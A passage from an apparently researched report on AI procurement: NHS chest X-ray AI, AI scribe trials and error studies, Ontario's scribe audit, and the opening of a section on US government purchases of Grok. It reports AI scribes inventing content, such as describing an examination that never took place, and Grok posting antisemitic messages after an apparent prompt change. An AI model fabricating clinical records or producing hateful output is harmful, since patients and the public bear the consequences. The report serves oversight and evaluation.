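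ONC's objection has some merit, since a model card helps only if somebody at the hospital reads and understands it. An alert reader could have learned from a card for the original Epic model that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes. The card would also have listed the AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, which Epic's customers could already see. The rule requires vendors to describe their tests without requiring hospitals to run their own.

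## Chest imaging AI in the English NHS: what tender panels scored

The English NHS produced many purchase records when it bought AI for chest X-rays and CT scans, whereas few exist to explain why hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model. In June 2023 the government announced the £21 million AI Diagnostic Fund. The money went to 12 regional imaging networks, which coordinate scanning across the trusts that run NHS hospitals. The programme covered 66 of England's 124 acute trusts.

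Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, studied the purchase while much of it was still under way. They conducted 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and analysed 166 documents, including specifications and scoring summaries. Documents from the time are better evidence of why buyers chose a product than buyers' later memories. But the researchers spoke to only three suppliers and no patients, and one of the two networks that did not take part in the study was struggling badly with the programme.

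By the time a panel met to choose a product, ministers had set aside the money and trusts had agreed to take part. The scoring sheets can therefore explain why a network bought one tool instead of another, but not why the NHS was buying chest AI at all. Ramsay and colleagues attribute that to long waits, staff shortages and political interest in AI.

### What NICE had found

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. In draft advice from March 2023, three months before ministers announced the fund, NICE (2023) said the NHS should use chest X-ray AI only in research when GPs refer patients with suspected lung cancer.

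NICE's final report, titled *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer*, came out on 28 September 2023. The reviewers looked for evidence on 14 products and found none for ten. After widening their search, they had 11 studies, all retrospective, and only one was clearly about patients referred by GPs. Chest X-ray AI had no trial comparable to MASAI, the randomised trial of mammography AI in Sweden.

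Most people a GP sends for a chest X-ray do not have cancer. Hospital patients are more likely to have it, often at a later stage that is easier to see, so a tool tested on them may do worse on GP patients. NICE warned that the software could miss cancers or lead to unnecessary CT scans, and might take up more of radiologists' time. It concluded that the software "should not be used for clinical decision making" until there was more evidence.

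Five weeks later the fund was allocating its money, according to Digital Health's *AI Diagnostic Fund worth £21m to be shared by 64 NHS trusts* (2023). NICE allowed access through research, company money or "non-core NHS funding", and a one-off fund arguably counts as the last of these, so the allocation conflicted with NICE's position less than it appears to. NICE's overview also named the fund as a way to gather the missing evidence, through evaluations at the winning trusts. But the networks bought the tools to support decisions about patients, which is hard to reconcile with NICE's conclusion. The best defence of the programme was that it would produce evidence, and that defence depended heavily on how well trusts could collect it.

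### From framework to contract

The purchase had six steps:

1. *National framework.* Suppliers applied to join an approved list. They had to show that they met the rules on medical devices, data protection and cybersecurity, and that they could serve several NHS sites.
2. *Local specification.* Each network described what it wanted. NHS England, which ran the programme, supplied a template, and experienced networks shared sample questions.
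3. *Bids.* Suppliers chose which networks to approach. Each network received between four and nine bids, with a mean of 6.6.
4. *Independent scoring.* Radiologists, radiographers, IT staff and others on the panel each assessed the bids alone.
5. *Consensus.* The panel met to agree on scores and pick a winner.
6. *Contract.* Once the national programme had approved the choice, either one trust signed on behalf of the network or each trust signed its own contract.

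Some trusts already worked with a supplier, and their clinicians preferred a product they knew. Independent scoring against written criteria made it harder for one trust's favourite to win by default.

### A pass mark and a score

Suppliers had to meet a safety condition at the first step, when they joined the framework. Every bidder had therefore met it, so panels could not use it to choose between them and, instead, relied on scores. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), the team's full report, summarises the scoring criteria at ten networks.

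| Criterion | Networks using it | Weight | Winner's rank on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 10 | 40–80% | 1st to 3rd |
| Price | 10 | 20–50% | 1st to 7th |
| Social value | 6 | 10% | 1st, where reported |
| Cultural fit | 5 | 10% | 1st to 5th |
| Sustainability | 1 | 10% | 1st |

In most networks the winner came first on quality and did less well on price. In a few it was the other way round.

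The weights could decide the result. In an invented example, bid A gets 80 for quality and 50 for price, and bid B gets 70 and 80. If quality counts for 80% and price for 20%, A wins by 74 to 72. If each counts for half, B wins by 75 to 65. Both bidders have passed the safety condition, which adds nothing to either total. If B's tool misses half as many cancers as A's, the difference helps B only to the extent that the panel reflected it in the quality mark.

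The scoring records therefore mostly support the view that safety was a pass-or-fail condition while capability earned points. Some uncertainty remains because "quality" was a broad heading that covered clinical effectiveness, and some panels may have asked about missed cancers under it. But no network gave safety its own weight, so a bidder with a weak answer on missed cancers could have made up the marks elsewhere.

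Tests suggest that tools that meet a pass-or-fail condition can still differ in how safe they are, so the condition alone is probably not enough. Ahmed Maiter, a doctor in Sheffield, and colleagues ran seven commercial tools on X-rays from the same 5,235 patients, 1.4% of whom had a visible lung cancer. Sensitivity ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%, according to Hall (2026). The sample had just over 70 cancers, of which the least sensitive tool found about 15 and the most sensitive about 56. All seven tools had the CE mark, which manufacturers need to sell a medical device in the European Union (Applied Radiation Oncology's *Study Highlights Variability in AI Software for Lung Cancer Detection* (2026)).

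EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* reported that some of the tools that found more cancers also raised many more false alarms, and that different tools often flagged different patients. The study tested the software without a radiologist, so the differences may be smaller in daily use. It came out in May 2026, about two years after most of the panels had chosen their tools.

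### Telling the bids apart

Some panel members told Ramsay and colleagues that they didn't know enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Suppliers sent large amounts of documentation, some of it very technical, and panel members worried about missing important details. Some networks responded by having each member score only the criteria in their own field. One radiologist thought the products gave very similar results and said it would be "extremely difficult to pick which one's best".

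Bids were also poorly adapted to local conditions. For example, diagrams of how a tool would connect to the hospital's computers did not match the systems described in the specification. Some panels judged bids on paper alone, while others also saw presentations. Interviewees suggested that seeing a tool run on their own imaging systems would have helped.

A panel could have used such a demonstration to answer a practical question that it could not answer from the paperwork. To learn about safety as well, it would have needed to run each tool on several hundred of its own old X-rays, including some with known cancers, and count the misses. Testing six or seven bidders this way would have been a lot of work, but the networks could have shared it because they were choosing from the same 16 suppliers.

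Every network had to consider equality and diversity, but this rarely changed the choice, and some interviewees called it "box-ticking". Equality is also a safety issue, because if a tool does worse in one group of patients, people in that group are more likely to have a cancer missed. NICE had asked for research on whether the software works for younger women who do not smoke, people with several illnesses, and people whose X-rays are hard to take clearly, such as those with scoliosis.

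Two of the 16 suppliers won contracts, one with six networks and the other with three. A tenth network was still choosing. The Australian company Annalise.ai announced in June 2024 that it was the preferred provider for six networks, which together perform 2.8 million chest X-rays a year, more than a third of England's total (Signify Research's *SPI Medical Imaging* (2024)).

The panels may have agreed because these two products were the best. But the panels were not fully independent. They worked from the same template and shared questions, so a gap in one specification could easily appear in the others. Any weakness in the leading product would now affect a large share of the country's patients.

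### Safety work after the choice

Much of the detailed safety work began after the contracts were signed. Each trust needed approval from its own clinical safety officers, based on a log of possible hazards. One radiologist who led a network complained that "at the end of it there's no change to actually what we're doing". At one site, though, the hazard review led to a formal training log, because the hospital could not keep untrained staff from using the AI by setting access person by person.

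As the main safeguard, staff had to finish their own assessment before looking at the AI's, and their own judgement took precedence. American radiologists had the same instruction for mammography software in 1998, and nobody checked that they followed it. The safeguard also doesn't cover prioritisation, which eight of the ten networks wanted. Such a tool sorts the queue before anyone has seen the X-ray, so a patient whose cancer it overlooks may wait longer than they would without it.

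Some trusts first ran the software silently, in "shadow mode", as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's sepsis model. Annalise's software can report 124 findings, and seven trusts in Greater Manchester used shadow mode to decide which of them should move an X-ray up the queue. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that the best set of findings had a sensitivity of 95.9% and an estimated specificity of 79.1%.

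The study measured sensitivity in 1,282 patients whose cancers were visible on the X-ray, so the figure leaves out cancers that X-rays do not show. At this specificity, about a fifth of all patients would move up the queue. The study's figures imply that about 1 in 100 GP patients had lung cancer, in which case only about 4% of the prioritised X-rays would belong to someone with the disease. This was a proper local evaluation, but it was meant to configure a tool that the trusts had already installed.

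### Eighteen months late

NHS England expected contracts by November 2023 and working tools from December. In the three networks the researchers studied most closely, trusts signed in March, May and September 2024. The tools were live in 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025.

Suppliers that lost bids caused part of the delay. Every network received queries from them, and some faced accusations of bias or legal challenges. Trusts also had different computer systems and approval forms, so staff often had to repeat work at each one. Many clinicians managed the project on top of their normal jobs. Ramsay and colleagues do not report that any trust was delayed by evidence that a tool was dangerous.

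Trusts went live when they were ready rather than in random order, so those still waiting made a poor comparison group for the evaluation. Trusts also struggled to supply data. The fund required figures from before the AI arrived, but only eight of 11 networks had submitted them when the researchers checked, and details of cancer diagnoses were often missing. Suppliers held data on accuracy and safety but only sometimes shared it with hospitals.

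Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (March 2026) covers the second phase of the team's research. Where the researchers could measure this, the AI had prioritised about 90% of the X-rays that readers found highly suspicious. Follow-up rose at some trusts and fell at others, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Overall costs were lower than before the AI, though records of setup costs were incomplete. The gain in patients' health was negligible. Staff liked the tools, but one trust had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt.

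Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the researchers, was most surprised by how poorly equipped many trusts were to monitor the effects. Their ability to do so had apparently played no part in funding decisions. This weakens the defence that the programme was a way to gather the evidence NICE had asked for.

### Faster reports, no faster diagnosis

Stronger evidence came from the randomised trial LungIMPACT, which began in July 2023, just after ministers announced the fund. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on 93,326 X-rays requested by GPs at five NHS trusts. On randomly chosen days, the AI moved abnormal X-rays to the front of the queue.

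| Median time from X-ray | With AI prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the first difference is larger than chance would explain. Reports arrived 13 hours sooner, but patients then waited just as long for a CT scan. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, staff did not use AI prioritisation. They reported each X-ray immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Woznitza and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not use AI to prioritise chest X-rays from GPs.

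The AI software ran on every day of the study, so the trial did not test whether it helps staff find cancers. UCLH (2026), the hospital trust that led the trial, also stressed that the trial left the usual care pathway unchanged. But the results include how the AI and the hospital's own report classified the X-rays of the 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer.

| | AI: abnormal | AI: normal |
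|---|---|---|
| Hospital report: abnormal | 450 | 22 |
| Hospital report: normal | 53 | 33 |

The AI marked 503 of these X-rays (90%) as abnormal, and the hospital reports described 472 (85%) as abnormal. The 53 patients whose X-rays were abnormal only according to the AI (lower left) waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both readings were abnormal. Some of them might have been diagnosed earlier if staff had acted on the AI's result. The 22 patients whose X-rays were abnormal only according to the hospital reports (upper right) might have waited longer if staff had trusted the AI over their own reading. "Abnormal" here covers any finding, so in some cases the AI may have marked something other than the cancer.

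Checking the AI's results would also take time. The AI disagreed with the hospital's report on 30% of all X-rays. Experts reviewed most of these disagreements and found nothing that needed action in 81% of them.

On 11 June 2026, less than three months after the trial came out, the government announced £20 million to extend chest X-ray AI to every trust in England by 2029 (Digital Health, *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS*, 2026). The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* called the technology "proven" and said that more than four million patients had already received a faster diagnosis or all-clear. As evidence, it cited early data in which radiologists took an average of four days to analyse scans, compared with eight days "for the most complex cases previously". This wording does not make clear whether the two figures cover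 the same kinds of case.

Faster reports are consistent with the trial, and a quicker all-clear has some value for the great majority of patients, who do not have cancer. The claim that the tools speed up cancer diagnosis is harder to support. The announcement did not mention LungIMPACT. It described the tools as a "second pair of eyes" for radiologists, and trusts could use them that way without letting them sort the queue.

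## AI scribes: what hospitals knew when they bought them

Much of the demand for AI scribes came from doctors, whereas English hospitals got chest X-ray software through a national fund. An *ambient scribe* listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which many doctors otherwise finish at home in the evening. Doctors often do two hours of paperwork for every hour with patients, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Hospitals bought scribes mainly to reduce this paperwork, and many bought them before a randomised trial had shown whether they did.

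### From conversation to draft

The doctor records the conversation with the patient, usually on a phone. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, and a large language model rewrites the transcript as a note under the usual headings, such as history, examination and plan. The doctor then edits the draft and signs it, which makes it part of the patient's record. A scribe has to interpret a whole conversation, as *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* explains, so it can go wrong in more ways than older dictation software, which typed only what the doctor chose to say.

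*Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a scribe in a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic mistranscribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg*, or "plant care", an error that is easy to spot. Another draft from the same clinic advised a heart patient who had described a history of cancer to continue chemotherapy. This error is more dangerous because it reads like an ordinary line in a note.

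*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such errors were in a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis. Doctors checked 356 drafts of their own notes.

| Error | What the draft does | Share of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out something the doctor would have included | 18% |
| Invention | Adds something nobody said | 11.5% |
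| Wrong inclusion or attribution | Misuses something that somebody did say | 9.3% |
| Bias | Includes or omits something that could lead to unfair treatment | 1.1% |

One draft listed an anxiety drug as the patient's when it was the spouse's. Another included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. The doctors rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, and 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error in the two highest of six harm grades.

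A doctor reviewing a scribe's note can see a wrong drug name on the page, but has to remember what the patient said to notice an omission, perhaps after seeing ten other people. A tired doctor may approve a note with either error.

### Adoption before the trials

*Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 43 non-profit US health systems in September and October 2024 about 37 uses of AI. Scribes were the only use that every system was at least developing or piloting. Six systems had deployed them fully and another 20 in limited areas. Of the systems working on AI for clinical documentation, 53% reported a high degree of success, compared with 38% for tools that predict risks such as sepsis and 19% for diagnosis.

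These systems belong to an institute that promotes health IT, so they were probably ahead of most. In an American Hospital Association survey the same year, just under a third of hospitals said they used generative AI through their record software. Use has since grown. The University of California, San Francisco, reported that 698 of its 1,565 doctors in one study had adopted a scribe by April 2025. In a presentation of their trial at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, Afshar and Baumann (2026) reported that scribes were drafting 64% of eligible notes there by January 2026.

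Poon and colleagues also asked health systems why they wanted AI. Reducing the burden on staff was among the top two goals for 72% of them, and patient safety or quality was for 56%. Three-quarters of the systems always measured how much staff used a tool, but only 17% always measured whether it affected some groups of patients differently.

The survey closed on 20 October 2024. The trial that UCLA Health describes as the first randomised test of scribes began two weeks later, and its results came out in November 2025. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro conclude in *AI Scribes* (2026) that adoption ran well ahead of robust evidence of safety and efficacy. They say adoption was fast because the tools work well enough, they address a real problem for clinicians, and most have avoided regulation as medical devices. A vendor that doesn't have to prove its product is safe also gains little by publishing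 safety data.

### "The products are probably going to work"

Few hospitals let researchers study how they buy software. Glover, Pachamanova and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding “shiny objects” and heeding “red flags”*, studied a US academic medical centre with about 1,200 beds. They interviewed eight clinicians and administrators about two completed purchases, one of them an AI scribe, and read the tender files. They also observed three meetings of the hospital's IT committee and interviewed three executives. Two of the five authors are leaders at the hospital, so the team had good access but also an interest in how the purchases look.

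One interviewee believed the scribe's vendor led its market and inferred that its products were "probably going to work." Another had seen little more than displays of the new product but said, "I could already tell that it's going to be a better product." Neither remark refers to a test of the notes, and Glover and colleagues do not describe one.

In choosing the scribe, the hospital also drew on its experience with the vendor's dictation software and consulted comparable health systems. Staff raised concerns about generative AI with the vendor and told doctors about the risks as well as the benefits. The hospital then started with about 30 clinicians who saw many outpatients and added one department at a time.

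The other purchase, a tool for messages and referrals between clinicians, also came from a vendor that staff had considered a market leader. The vendor failed to deliver promised functions, the tool did not connect properly to the hospital's records, and the hospital abandoned it after two years. Market position can therefore mislead buyers, but the researchers deliberately picked one success and one failure, so the pair cannot show how often a market leader's product disappoints. Success meant that the technology worked as intended, on time and within budget, so it does not tell us how many errors reached patients' records.

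A vendor's reputation is still some evidence, because a scribe that crashed daily or produced unreadable notes would lose customers and draw complaints from other hospitals. But those hospitals can pass on only what they have found out. If they track how many doctors use the scribe, as most of the health systems Poon studied did, a buyer who phones five of them will learn that doctors like it. If each of the five had instead compared 1,000 signed notes with recordings and found no serious errors, their combined results could rule out a serious error rate above about 1 in 1,700. Without such checks, five recommendations are weak evidence about rare errors, and they may not be independent if each hospital chose the market leader because the others had.

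According to one executive, the committee says no more often than yes, because a hospital could spend four years and $20 million on a project "just to trash it later." The executive was describing a financial risk. A hospital would easily notice a failed project of that size, but it could consider a scribe successful even if the scribe occasionally recorded the wrong dose.

### What doctors gained

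*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial in which Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Afshar and Baumann's trial in Wisconsin tested a third product, Abridge, with 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. It used a *stepped-wedge* design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool, in random order. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, gives the effect sizes from Wisconsin.

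| | UCLA | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 238 | 66 |
| Length | 2 months | 24 weeks |
| Time writing notes | 9.5% less with Nabla, no clear change with DAX | About 20 minutes less per day |
| Burnout | Scores about 7% better | 0.44 points lower on a five-point scale |

Nabla saved little time at UCLA. Its users cut 41 seconds from the average note, but doctors without a scribe also became 18 seconds faster, which leaves a difference of 23 seconds. For a doctor with 20 patients a day, that is less than eight minutes. The doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, so it may have saved more time in those visits. In Wisconsin, clinicians typically used the scribe for about 71% of their notes, which may partly explain the larger saving there.

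Burnout fell in both trials, but these results are less certain than the time savings. Doctors know whether they have a scribe, and those who volunteer to try one may expect to feel better. At UCLA, burnout was also a secondary outcome, and the researchers said the result needed confirmation. In Wisconsin, it was one of the two main outcomes, and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. Professional fulfilment, the other main outcome, rose slightly, but not enough to meet the trial's standard of significance.

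A third randomised trial, in which clinicians tried two scribes in turn, also found less burnout and less time on notes, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study without a control group, found that the share of clinicians with burnout at six health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days. The time saved probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. A comparison of 1,809 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians found about 16 minutes less documentation per eight scheduled hours, and one of the researchers told Mass General Brigham that such a modest reduction was unlikely to fully explain the change in burnout. Doctors interviewed after the Wisconsin trial described lower stress and more attention to the patient, benefits that measurements of time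 would not capture.

The benefit of an AI scribe also depends on what it replaces. In a small emergency department study described in the 2026 review, doctors with an AI scribe spent 4.3 minutes in the notes per adult patient, compared with 1.8 minutes for doctors with a human scribe.

Hospitals may also gain financially. UCSF reported that doctors who adopted scribes generated 5.8% more relative value units, the measure of work on which American doctors' payments are based. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use scribes, so those who adopted them may already have been taking on more patients. A hospital finance director could still find the figure attractive.

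### How many notes contain errors

Neither of the two larger trials used note errors or patient harm as a main outcome. UCLA asked its doctors how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies, and the average answer was close to "occasionally". The most common inaccuracies were omissions and wrong pronouns. The doctors reported one mild adverse event.

The Wisconsin team had a language model grade 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. These averages show that most notes were good, but a few could still have been dangerous. If 99 of every 100 notes scored 4.5 and the other scored 1, the average would still be above 4.4.

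Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, looked for individual errors in 565 notes that three commercial scribes produced from 142 recorded or scripted consultations. AI models proposed thousands of possible errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one error survived this check. Two doctors, one of them unconnected with the study, reviewed 33 of the surviving findings and upheld 32.

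Two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes on telephone consultations. In one consultation, the doctor said an examination was impossible, but the note described the rash as if someone had looked at it. The scribes had no access to patient records in this study, so they may have made some mistakes they would avoid in a hospital. Excluding invented names and dates, which a record would have supplied, lowers the rate to 24.8%.

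The headline figure also depends on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of proposed errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes they sampled had an error. A buyer therefore cannot compare vendors' published error rates without knowing how each vendor counted. The lead author works for Composo, which sells software for checking AI output, and has a commercial reason to emphasise this problem, but the team published all its findings and methods, so others can repeat the count.

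Human notes also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same visits. They also cite a comparison in which 30 raters, who did not know who had written each note, preferred human notes to those of 11 AI scribes on every measure of quality. Neither study measured whether anyone was harmed.

### Too few visits to find rare harm

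UCLA's doctors used a scribe in about 15,250 visits. If none of these led to serious harm, the rule of three would exclude a serious-harm rate above roughly 1 in 5,000. But two months may be too short to detect some harms, because a wrong diagnosis in a note may cause no harm until another doctor relies on it a year later.

Showing that scribes are no worse than ordinary notes would take many more visits. Suppose ordinary notes lead to harm in 1 visit in 1,000 and scribes double that rate. A trial would need about 23,500 visits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. UCLA's trial had roughly that many, but its doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits. At that rate of use, the difference between the groups would be smaller, and a trial would need around 165,000 visits in each.

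The Wisconsin trial covered more than 71,000 notes, including those from before the clinicians got the scribe. Its researchers chose the number of participants needed to detect a change in well-being. None of the trials was large enough to detect a rare harm, even if scribes doubled its rate.

### Errors that the buyers had seen

Ontario's buyers had evidence of errors before they decided. The province's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, tested each scribe on its approved list for healthcare providers with two simulated consultations. All 20 approved systems had at least one problem. Nine invented information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details, according to *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*.

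The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that the evaluators had noted these inaccuracies at the time. But Tech Newsday reported in *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* that the accuracy of the scribes' notes counted for only 4% of a bidder's score, while a presence in Ontario counted for as much as 30%. A vendor could have scored zero for accuracy and still been approved. Five vendors were approved without submitting the required privacy and security assessments.

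The minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors had occurred in testing and not with real patients (Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*). That is true, and there were no reports of patient harm, but it is a weak defence because tests are meant to find problems before patients are involved. Two consultations per system were too few to rank the vendors fairly. Still, all 20 systems made mistakes even in so short a test, which gave the buyer good reason to run a longer one.

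### The case for buying early

Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, defended Ontario's programme in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). Falk argued that the audit had examined scribes from 2024, that the industry had long known that scribes make things up, and that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review of AI generated notes."

There is a reasonable case for buying on these terms. A doctor reads the scribe's draft before it enters the record, and the scribe doesn't choose treatments or decide who gets a scan. If the software works poorly, the hospital can switch it off. Waiting also has risks, since exhausted doctors make mistakes, and Coiera and Fraile-Navarro argue that a full assessment has to count the errors scribes might prevent.

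The risk is greater than it looks because doctors base treatment on notes. In one project that Coiera and Fraile-Navarro describe, experts judged that about one in six AI-drafted pre-anaesthesia assessments would have made clinical decisions worse. Errors may also spread to other software that uses the note.

Dropping an AI scribe also gets harder with time. At UW Health, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35 as the AI spread, which cut costs by $4.4 million. The hospital would have to find human scribes again if it dropped the software. Nearly all of the ten clinicians interviewed after the trial said they would be disappointed or consider leaving if the hospital took the AI scribe away. Starting with 30 clinicians, as Glover's hospital did, keeps the decision reversible for a while, but errors already in patients' records remain after the contract ends.

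### How carefully doctors read

The case for buying early depends most on clinicians reviewing the drafts. In the Davis pilot, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of drafts unchanged. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% of words changed to 69.3%.

A doctor who reads carefully might still leave many drafts unedited. When the Davis doctors checked drafts for the study, they found nothing wrong with 68% of them. The editing figures also cannot show whether the doctors who changed a few words caught the important errors.

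A better test is to plant mistakes and see whether doctors notice them. Joshua Biro and colleagues did this in a 2025 simulation with 20 primary care doctors, using AI drafts of replies to patients' messages. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the planted errors. A doctor has a better chance of spotting a false statement in a visit note, having been in the room, but the study is still direct evidence that a doctor's approval does not make a draft safe. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* lists several reasons clinicians miss errors, including lack of time, lack of training in checking facts, and *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily.

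Thorough checking also uses up the time that scribes are supposed to save. If a scribe saves an average of 23 seconds a note, a doctor who spends an extra 30 seconds checking the draft against memory takes longer than before. Hospitals that buy scribes to save time therefore rely on doctors to keep the notes safe by doing a check they have a reason to rush.

Doctors who catch errors seldom report them. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines comments that doctors at one large US hospital system sent through a scribe's app. Over 16 months, 470 doctors used the scribe in 50,123 visits but commented on only 467 of those visits (0.93%), and 415 of the doctors never commented. Wrong drug names, doses and instructions made up the largest group of safety comments. At Davis, where researchers asked doctors to check for errors, the doctors found fault with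 32% of drafts. The two hospitals may have used different products, but the wide gap suggests that voluntary comments miss most errors.

### Guidance and error reports

NHS England published its first guidance on scribes in April 2025. It told hospitals to appoint a clinical safety officer, identify the main risks and assess data protection, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). That October, NHS England announced plans for a national registry of suppliers, who would have to hold the lowest class of medical device registration and a current assessment against NHS digital standards, according to its *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025).

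The registry now lists 30 suppliers, which certify themselves. NHS England does only a preliminary check that their submissions are complete, endorses none of them, and leaves each NHS body to make its own purchase. The registry saves hospitals some paperwork but doesn't show them how often a product invents a diagnosis. When NHS England updated its guidance in July 2026, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* told hospitals to check that a scribe's certification matches what the scribe can do. For instance, a scribe that begins to suggest diagnoses may need stricter approval than one that only writes notes.

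*Regulating the drafting fiction*, an October 2026 review of official guidance from several countries, found that guidance on scribes consistently treats checking by clinicians as the main safeguard. The review calls this unstable because the underlying models change. A doctor may learn over several months that a scribe tends to muddle doses, and then an update replaces that fault with another. Afshar and Baumann had the same concern in Wisconsin, where the hospital had no control over updates and got no notice of them. Their team tracked daily measures of use and documentation to detect sudden shifts.

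In the United States, the patient safety organisation ECRI expanded its national reporting network in 2026 to cover errors by AI tools, including those that staff catch before they reach a patient. Reporting is confidential, and ECRI investigates each case and can warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. A national scheme can reveal a pattern that no single hospital would see, as doctors' reports about Chloromycetin did in the 1950s, but only if people recognise the errors and report them. When ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for safety, quality or compliance, 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% were not sure whether they had.

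## Grok and the United States government: safety findings inside a purchase

Ontario approved AI scribes after its own testers had seen them make mistakes. Similarly, some US government staff had raised safety concerns about the chatbot Grok before the main decisions to buy it. Grok comes from xAI, a company founded by Elon Musk, who advised President Donald Trump in early 2025. The Pentagon bought it for the military, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, offered it to every agency for 42 cents.

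The purchases are mostly public, but it is harder to establish what officials knew about safety, because journalists learned much of it from anonymous sources.

| Date | What happened | What the account rests on |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The National Security Agency found security concerns specific to Grok | Unnamed sources; the review is classified |
| July 2025 | The Pentagon made an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million | Public announcement |
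| July–August 2025 | GSA dropped a planned deal after Grok's antisemitic posts | Unnamed sources |
| August 2025 | A GSA official told staff to list Grok again | Internal email |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 passed GSA's safety testing | Unnamed GSA official |
| September 2025 | GSA offered Grok to agencies for $0.42 | Public announcement and purchase guide |
| January 2026 | A GSA team reported safety failures | Internal report quoted in the press |
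| February 2026 | The Pentagon agreed to use Grok in classified systems | Unnamed defence official |
| August 2026 | Grok went live on the military's main AI platform | Public announcement |

### Doubts before the first agreement

The National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, reviewed several language models in November 2024. People familiar with the review said it found security concerns with Grok that other models, including Anthropic's Claude, did not have, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). They said the finding discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

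The Pentagon's AI office also decided against Grok during the Biden administration, again according to unnamed sources. They said the office had trouble tracing the data behind the model, and that Grok had weak safeguards and did not follow federal standards for responsible AI. They also said xAI had done too little *red teaming*, in which a company attacks its own system to find faults. The sources all described Grok unfavorably, but they didn't say how much worse it was, and people who describe a secret review to a reporter can choose which findings to mention.

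In early July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Someone had apparently added an instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims. xAI apologised and blamed a software update.

Days later the Pentagon announced agreements with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each worth up to $200 million, as The Hill's *xAI scores Pentagon contract* reported. Doug Matty, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said adopting AI would help the department support its forces and keep its strategic advantage.

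xAI seems to have joined the group late. Glenn Parham, a former technical lead in the Pentagon's AI office, told NBC News on the record that there had been no discussions with the company before March 2025, when Parham left (The Deep Dive's *Elon Musk’s xAI Wins Classified Pentagon Access*). A former contracting official said the award "came out of nowhere", while the Pentagon had been considering other companies for months, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2025). Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, questioned whether Musk had received undue consideration. Neither account establishes that anyone intervened for xAI.

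All four companies benefited from the Pentagon's hurry. The awards were *other transaction agreements*, which mostly fall outside federal purchasing rules. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at a research group critical of the AI industry, said that testing and risk assessment normally take far longer than these awards allowed. Khlaaf also pointed out in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that the Pentagon had recently halved its office for operational testing.

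### Halted, then listed again

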